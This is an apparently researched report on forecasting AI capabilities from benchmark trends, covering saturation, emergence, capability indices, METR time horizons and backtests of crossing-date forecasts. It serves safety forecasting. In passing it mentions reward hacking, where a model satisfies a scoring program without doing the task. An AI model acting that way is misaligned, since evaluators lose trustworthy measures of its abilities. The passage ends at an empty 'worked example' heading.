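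Larger tests reduce the noise, and Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This is partly because their saturation index includes the standard error, which falls as the test grows. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Capability indices, the subject of the next section, instead rely more on harder benchmarks as easier ones saturate.

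### Scores stuck near zero

At the other end of the scale, a benchmark can be so hard that every model fails it. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on some hacking tasks has a 37% chance of failing all 200 tasks in a test. A score of zero on 200 tasks is consistent with any true rate up to about 1.5%. Even if the forecaster knew that scores followed a logistic curve with k = 1 and a ceiling of 100%, a true rate of 1.5% would put the midpoint about four years away, and a rate of 0.1% would put it about seven years away. In practice the forecaster wouldn't know k either, because it can't be estimated from scores that are all zero.

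Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor. With four options, a model that can answer 2% of the questions and guesses the rest should score 26.5%, which on 200 items is half a standard error above the 25% expected from pure guessing. The logistic curve has to start from 25% instead of zero, or lucky guesses will be counted as early progress.

### The debate over sudden jumps

Benchmark scores sometimes stay at the floor and then rise abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not predict it. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, forecasts based on benchmark trends will miss them.

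*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most sudden jumps in benchmark performance to the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer has m parts, and the model gets each part right independently with probability p. If it scores only when every part is right, its accuracy is about p^m. For a ten-part answer, as p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so the model's steady improvement shows up as a sudden jump in its score.

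Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many pieces were wrong, the improvement was smooth. Adding test questions also showed that small models with apparent scores of zero were doing better than chance. They then looked at claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

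Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. The 2022 paper included three tasks on which performance jumped under every available measure, including some that gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different points in training and found that performance on two exam benchmarks rose sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The jump remained when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error, so chance partly determined which models learned the skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based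 Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang (2025) studied larger populations of models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They examined 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on the six harder ones.

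These results are compatible. A skill may appear abruptly in a single training run, but a benchmark averages over many skills and a leaderboard over many models, so jumps at different points add up to a smooth rise. This supports extrapolating broad benchmarks more than narrow abilities, but a dangerous capability may be narrow.

The word "mirage" can also mislead. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps of an intrusion may gain nothing, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm. Schaeffer and colleagues provide an earlier signal, the success rate on single steps, which rises while the score for the whole task is still near zero. A forecaster can use this rate to calculate when the whole task should become feasible. If the model can notice and repair its own mistakes, the calculation will underestimate its chance of completing the task, and the warning will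 come too late.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them before calling a jump real. It also recommends looking inside the model for a measure of progress that changes before the visible jump.

### Predicting scores from loss or computing power

A forecaster might hope to get a steadier curve by plotting scores against something more closely tied to the causes of improvement than the date is. One candidate is the loss at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This loss falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Researchers have tried to extend these laws to scores on particular tasks, which they call downstream performance.

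*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or improved suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores for one research group's models went up and down, while scores for another's followed a smooth curve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar.

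The 39% shouldn't be read as the share of today's benchmarks that forecasters can extrapolate, because one of the two groups had no model above a billion parameters. Models that size are tiny by current standards and probably still scored near the floor on many tasks. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, but they do show that forecasters need to check each benchmark separately for a smooth curve.

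Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success by asking a different question. They estimated the score that a model can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute after developers have finished the later stages of training. Using about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, most with openly available weights, they fitted an upper boundary of the form

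q(z) = y0 + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), y0 is a floor and y0 + L is the ceiling. The boundary should have 98% of models at or below it. To place it there, the fitting method penalises each point by which a model exceeds the line 49 times as heavily as a point by which a model falls short.

The boundary is set at the 98th percentile of scores rather than the maximum because the best score tends to rise with the number of models tested, and because single results can be suspicious. For example, a model with about a billion parameters and "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Using the percentile makes the boundary steadier, but the frontier can lie above it.

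Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the following three months, repeating this three times between mid-2024 and March 2025. The share of models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the target on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, a version of GPQA, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. The boundary moved noticeably on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and less so on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

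An error of 2 percentage points is less precise than it sounds because, with a target of 98%, a 2-point shortfall means that 4% of models scored above the boundary instead of the intended 2%. It also doesn't show how far above the boundary they scored. The S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points on later models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. The fits therefore held for one period ahead, within the observed range of compute, on tasks where new training methods were not quickly changing the scores attainable with a given amount of compute.

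Where methods were improving, the boundary could move far. In a related analysis based on model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Hacking tasks, like mathematics problems, often have results that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train on. Forecasters should therefore probably expect them to behave more like MATH than like MMLU-Pro. To date a warning from such a boundary, forecasters would also need to predict how much compute developers will use and how fast the boundary will rise.

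### Recognising a bad saturation forecast

When a chart shows AI progress levelling off, a reader can first check the curve's midpoint. If it is close to the last data point, or if the ceiling is about twice the current best score, the forecast may only reflect the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe. A forecaster can also remove the latest few scores, then add them back one at a time, refitting the curve at each step. If the estimated ceiling rises each time, it will probably rise with the next model too. A later section covers backtesting, which does this more systematically.

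Evidence from outside the curve, such as an audit of the test items, should also support the ceiling. Without that, the forecaster should show a range of ceilings that fit about equally well, and the date at which the curve with each ceiling would reach the cut-off. A small error on past data is weak evidence for any single curve, especially if that curve has more adjustable parameters than its rivals or if the comparison uses the error measure the curve was designed to minimise.

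Benchmark scores can flatten while frontier models keep improving at their old pace. This could be happening when three scores on a 200-item test are 94%, 95% and 95%, when the leading developers have stopped reporting results on the benchmark, or when it has no tasks hard enough for the newest models.

Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should also specify what will run out, such as data centres or new training methods, and when. It compares the time-horizon forecast to official projections that repeatedly and wrongly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and to energy forecasts that made the same mistake about the growth of solar power year after year. These trends must all end eventually, but that doesn't make them likely to end in the year of the forecast.

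For people without such an account, the article suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law, under which a trend of unknown cause should last about as long again as it already has. If the current trend began in 2019, it is about seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. If it began in 2017, the chance is 18%. The article questions whether the law's assumption makes sense for AI, so these figures are only a rough starting point. But a forecaster who puts the chance of an imminent plateau at 70% should be able to explain what evidence, apart from the shape of the curve, accounts for the difference.

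## Putting many benchmarks and models on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who wants a longer trend needs a scale that remains useful after any one benchmark saturates. The main scales of this kind use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

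### A common scale for models and tasks

The two-parameter item response model gives the probability of success at a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function from the previous section, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty, in the same units. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

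The table places two invented models and three invented tasks on one scale.

| Task | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Model A (θ = 0) | Model B (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Hard | 4 | 1 | 2% | 12% |

The medium task separates A from B best, because its difficulty lies between their abilities and its discrimination is high. A new model C with an ability of 4 would succeed more than 99% of the time on the easy and medium tasks, so its ability would have to be estimated mainly from the hard task, where it would succeed 50% of the time.

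The method can also compare models that have no test in common. Suppose A has taken only the easy test, C only the hard one, and B both. When a = 1, the log-odds of success equal θ − b. B's log-odds are 3 on the easy test and −2 on the hard one, so the hard test is 5 units more difficult. A's ability is 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and C's ability equals the hard test's difficulty, so C is 4 units above A. This comparison depends entirely on B. If few models have taken both tests, errors in their scores distort the distance between all the earlier models and all the later ones.

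The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so analysts have to choose both by convention. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty, for instance, moves the zero point but leaves the predictions unchanged.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is a single scale of ability estimated from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats each benchmark as one large task and predicts a model's score on it:

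score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which corresponds to discrimination.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a fit that estimates every C, D and α together by looking for values that would make the observed scores likely. The fit uses no release dates or amounts of computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better. It allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others and for noise shrinking near 0% and 100%. The result is a best estimate and a 90% interval for each model. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

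Benchmarks gradually lose influence in this calculation as they saturate. If two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, one on which a model is expected to score 95% provides only about a fifth to a quarter as much information about the model's ability as one on which it is expected to score 50%.

The effect of one ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark's slope, α. Each extra point multiplies the odds, score/(1 − score), by exp(α). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. One point therefore raises the odds by 8% on WeirdML and by 23% on ARC-AGI. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so one point corresponded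 to an increase of about 15% in task length.

The same formula converts a benchmark cut-off into an ECI cut-off. A score of 60% corresponds to an ECI of D + ln(0.6/0.4)/α, which is 147.3 for ARC-AGI and 150.5 for WeirdML. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend in the ECI to issue a warning about a particular benchmark.

Models with similar scores are often hard to rank. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. The 0.8-point gap is far smaller than the width of the interval. However, the two scores probably share some of their uncertainty, because part of it is about how far the top of the scale is from the anchors at 130 and 150, so the ranking may be more reliable than it looks.

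The ECI has no maximum, but it needs a supply of hard tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on everything would get no ECI. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change a model's value even if nobody has retested it. Forecasters should keep a copy of the version they used.

Some problems with benchmark scores also affect the index, such as models being tuned to particular tests and developers reporting results selectively. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps mainly with selective reporting.

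Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so the index could understate a model's hacking ability. Epoch's Cyber ECI adds security benchmarks that the general index leaves out, which makes it a better starting point for a warning about cyberattacks.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to a profile page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

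### Principal components and Elo ratings

Principal component analysis is another way to combine benchmarks. It takes a table of models' scores and finds the weighted sums of scores, called components, that vary most from model to model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few components accounted for most of the variation, and used these to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks.

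This kind of scale works directly with percentage scores, so it has the same ceilings as the benchmarks. In the example above, C is as far above B as B is above A, but the total score on the easy and medium tasks rises by 98 points from A to B and by only 16 from B to C, as if progress had almost stopped. The standard method also needs a score for every model on every test, or some way to fill the gaps, which becomes harder as developers stop running old tests.

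Elo ratings, which come from chess, compare models with each other instead of with tasks. The probability that model X beats model Y is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400))

where R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Some public leaderboards use ratings of this kind to summarise people's votes between two models' answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* treats such paired-comparison systems as a separate family from item response models.

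Elo ratings have no ceiling either, but they are a poor basis for a capability threshold because they don't indicate whether a model can do any particular task. Two models that both fail to write a working attack could be 200 points apart because voters prefer one model's explanations. Epoch AI leaves Elo ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

### How METR measures a time horizon

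METR's time horizon replaces the arbitrary unit with human working time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, but people often mistake it for how long the model can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. For most tasks it pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work under much the same conditions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

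Next, METR's staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the results, and staff check for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

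ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes. This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time as its measure of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

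The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the model. The first is 10.7 times the second, which implies that β is about 0.41 and that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

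A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI models' results. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls in the flat stretch, where a small change in ability can change the horizon a lot.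 A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

*BRIDGE* (2026) did find a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take, using results from several benchmarks. Its method can therefore infer human times for benchmarks that nobody has timed, which would save a lot of money. If the flat stretch is real, though, the inferred times will be unreliable for tasks that take a few minutes.

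### Why the measurement loses precision at the top

METR has too few hard tasks, so its time horizon estimates for the best models are very imprecise. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

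The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at the doubling time of about 4.3 months that the Bayesian reanalysis estimates. The interval is too wide to tell whether a single new model is ahead of the trend, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster who treats this lower bound as exactly 16 hours will probably underestimate recent growth.

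Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four would cost at least $32,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

New tasks can also change the trend. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people more than eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the estimated doubling time for the trend since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers the larger set worth the change.

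METR published a bigger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

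Tasks that a program can check are the easiest both to train on and to put in a benchmark. The measured time horizon could therefore keep doubling while models improve more slowly at tasks that are harder to check, such as choosing a research direction.

The update also introduces an index called the MCI and includes an appendix on how METR models it. A forecaster who wants to join the MCI to the older time horizons should first compare the two measures on models that have both. Otherwise the forecaster could mistake a change of method for a change in AI progress, as might have happened in January.

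### Objections from Witkin and Marcus

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. METR had already pointed out that a program scores every task, that no other agents interfere, and that a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. It also rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. The original study tested models from early 2025 or before, and none succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

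METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones, but says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. This supports using the chart to estimate a rate of growth more than using it to infer what a model can do in a job. On real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. A later section considers the gap between benchmarks and real work.

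Witkin's other main criticism is of the human completion times. In the largest group of tasks in the original study, 286 successful attempts covered 97 tasks, about three per task. METR's staff recruited most of the participants through their professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin says rewarded slow work, but it also paid bonuses for speed. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job, and compares them to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Witkin also estimates that about a third of these tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

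If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

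A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. Errors in the human times could move the date in a warning such as "a model will complete 160-hour tasks by June" by about that much, while barely changing the estimated rate of growth. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the chart suggests.

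In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% success standard low and arbitrary, and argues that Claude Mythos Preview had not exhausted METR's tasks because it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success. The chart also covers only software work. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates, though nobody has measured it.

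The right success rate for a warning depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Someone who can try again unnoticed may need only a 50% success rate, since five independent attempts would then succeed at least once 97% of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, and repeating those tasks would not have helped. If one mistake would expose the attacker, even 80% may be too low.

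### Dates, unreleased models and elicitation

Forecasters who use the same scale can still get different trends if they date models differently. METR's chart uses release dates, but developers finish models earlier and can use them internally before release. A constant three-month delay shifts the whole trend three months later without changing its slope. If delays grow, progress looks slower than it is. Suppose two models are finished ten months apart and differ by 10 ECI points, but the first is released after one month and the second after three. Their release dates are twelve months apart, so a gain of 1 point a month appears as 0.83.

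Release dates suit warnings about what the public could do with a model. For dangers that begin inside the developer, such as automated AI research, the date when staff first had access to the model is more relevant, but outsiders seldom know that date.

Leaving out unreleased models can also hide recent progress. Anthropic had estimated from its released models that they were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included newer, unreleased models and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with that interval. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the results from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude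 Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, and that the internal results rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even public series have gaps. METR's chart had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 after its May 2026 update, so its highest point may not have been the true frontier.

Elicitation also affects the trend. If testers give every model the same prompts, tools and budget, differences in score come mainly from the models. If they look for the best set-up for each model, the scores are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, which is usually more useful for a warning. METR is closer to the second approach, since it chooses a scaffold for each model and fixes spurious failures.

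Switching from one approach to the other partway through a series creates a false jump. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters. If a new scaffold doubled every model's time horizon and testers adopted it in June, the series would gain an extra doubling that month, or about four months of progress. Testing an older model with the new scaffold would show how much of the jump came from the scaffold. METR took a step toward this in February 2026, when it measured time horizons using the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds, according to its *Notes*.

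Results also depend on how much testers spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure from July 2026 called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Because the measure is itself a budget, testers don't have to choose one level of spending at which to compare models. So far it covers only one task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, very uncertain.

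## Fitting the trend and computing the probability of crossing a threshold

The quickest way to turn a capability index into a forecast is to fit a straight line to the frontier and extend it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this in late 2025. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the line implied a rise of about 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive, partly because AI systems that help with AI research could change the trend.

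A line like this gives a date for crossing any threshold but no probability. To estimate one, a forecaster needs to know how far off such lines usually are, and the best evidence is how the same method would have performed in the past.

### Backtesting with an expanding window

In a backtest, a forecaster fits a method to early data only and judges it on its predictions of later data. Removing models at random and predicting them from the rest would be much easier than forecasting, because the fit could use models released both before and after each missing one.

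Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting frontier performance on a benchmark. They built on 2024 work by David Owen, who related BIG-Bench scores to training compute. They report that Owen could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

Two of the six methods predict a score directly, using a logistic curve, from either the release date or the compute used in pretraining. The other four go through a measure of general ability. They fit a straight line to the frontier models,

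z = cx + d

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute and z is ability, and then convert ability into a score y:

y = σ(ez + f)

Ability is either a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, or PC-1, the first principal component of its scores on several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues expected weak and strong models to follow the same relation between ability and score, so they fitted the second equation to every model. This gave them more data than fitting it to the few frontier models alone.

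They used 38 models and six benchmarks, and sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two groups and predicted the third, and so on (an expanding window). At each step they calculated PC-1 only from data available by then, and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

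| Measure of ability | Predicting from compute | Predicting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method, which predicted PC-1 from the release date and then the benchmark score from PC-1, was typically off by about 8 percentage points. That error was a third smaller than when predicting the score from the date alone. Dates worked better than compute with either measure of ability, possibly because a release date also reflects improvements in training methods and a compute figure does not.

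These error estimates are rough because each group had only nine or ten models, few of them at the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be noise. Choosing the best of six methods on the same test also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. A test that covers a few months provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, like those Pimpale and colleagues went on to make.

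### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

For these forecasts, they predicted Elo from a model's release date, then benchmark score from Elo. This method came second in the backtest, but they used it because nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating. They made a low-elicitation forecast from their own runs of 17 models with one simple scaffold. For a high-elicitation forecast, they added the best public results, which often came from scaffolds designed for the benchmark. The scaffold made a big difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one.

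They also covered Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76% with a simple scaffold, 81% at best |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

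The best scores come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which notes that the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The Cybench score is from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic ran on 39 of the 40 challenges. The simple-scaffold figure is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4%. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) gives a top score of 76.8% from the benchmark's own leaderboard.

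The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 22 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the choice of scaffold to make a difference of 33 points, but the difference was about 5, so newer models evidently depended much less on a good scaffold. The comparison is approximate because Vals AI's scaffold isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used. They had warned that this might happen, since most of their data came from before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use more computing time on each answer.

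The high-elicitation forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Neither miss is very surprising given a typical backtest error of 9.5 points, but Cybench is the closest of the three benchmarks to a dangerous capability, and a warning based on that forecast would have come late. The Cybench miss may have been even larger, because Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that it had marked some successful submissions as failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% with the grading corrected and on a slightly smaller set of challenges.

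Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90%, or expert level on RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | January 2028 | | By September 2026 |
| Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026, with corrected grading |
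| RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |

The forecast of March 2026 was only a month off, partly by luck. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, well below the forecast for January. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which a commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* called a huge discontinuous jump. On Cybench, models passed 90% about two months before the 95% interval began. RE-Bench's interval contained the outcome, but it spanned nearly eight years, too wide to be much use for planning.

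### Where the uncertainty comes from

A crossing probability has to allow for errors in the frontier's current level and growth rate, the position of the threshold, and the assumed form of the trend. It also has to allow for scatter, because a new model can score above or below the trend line even if the line is known exactly.

Measurement error depends on the scale. For METR's time horizon, the published intervals often run from half to twice the estimate, mainly because METR has so few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes further uncertainty that those intervals leave out. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also noisy, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that seem longest probably have the most exaggerated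 times. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out that it has no effect. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 30% reduction puts a model about two months further back on the trend.

Scales that combine many benchmarks can be more precise for the strongest models. On the scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the median standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth, because developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. These standard errors are calculated on the assumption that capability can be measured on a single scale, which the paper says its data do not settle.

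Changing the tasks or scaffold partway through a series adds to the error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the data. Benchmark versions and testing procedures had changed, few records linked capability to resources such as compute, and many of the observations came from a small number of sources. The paper argues that a crossing date means little unless the stated uncertainty covers such changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows one way to handle them. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so it retested important models and now leaves the old results off its default chart.

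Estimated growth rates depend heavily on which models a forecaster compares. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates growth from Anthropic's record-setting models, using index values read off a chart. Claude Mythos scored 9 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 61 days earlier, for a rate of 54 points a year. The rate is 44 points a year when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, the previous record-setter. If each value has a standard error of 2 points, the rate over 61 days has a standard error of about 17 points a year. A longer series reduces this error but includes older models from a time when the pace may have been different.

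The threshold is often the least certain quantity. In the earlier cyberattack example, it was based on specialists' opinions about what score a dangerous model would get.

### A worked example

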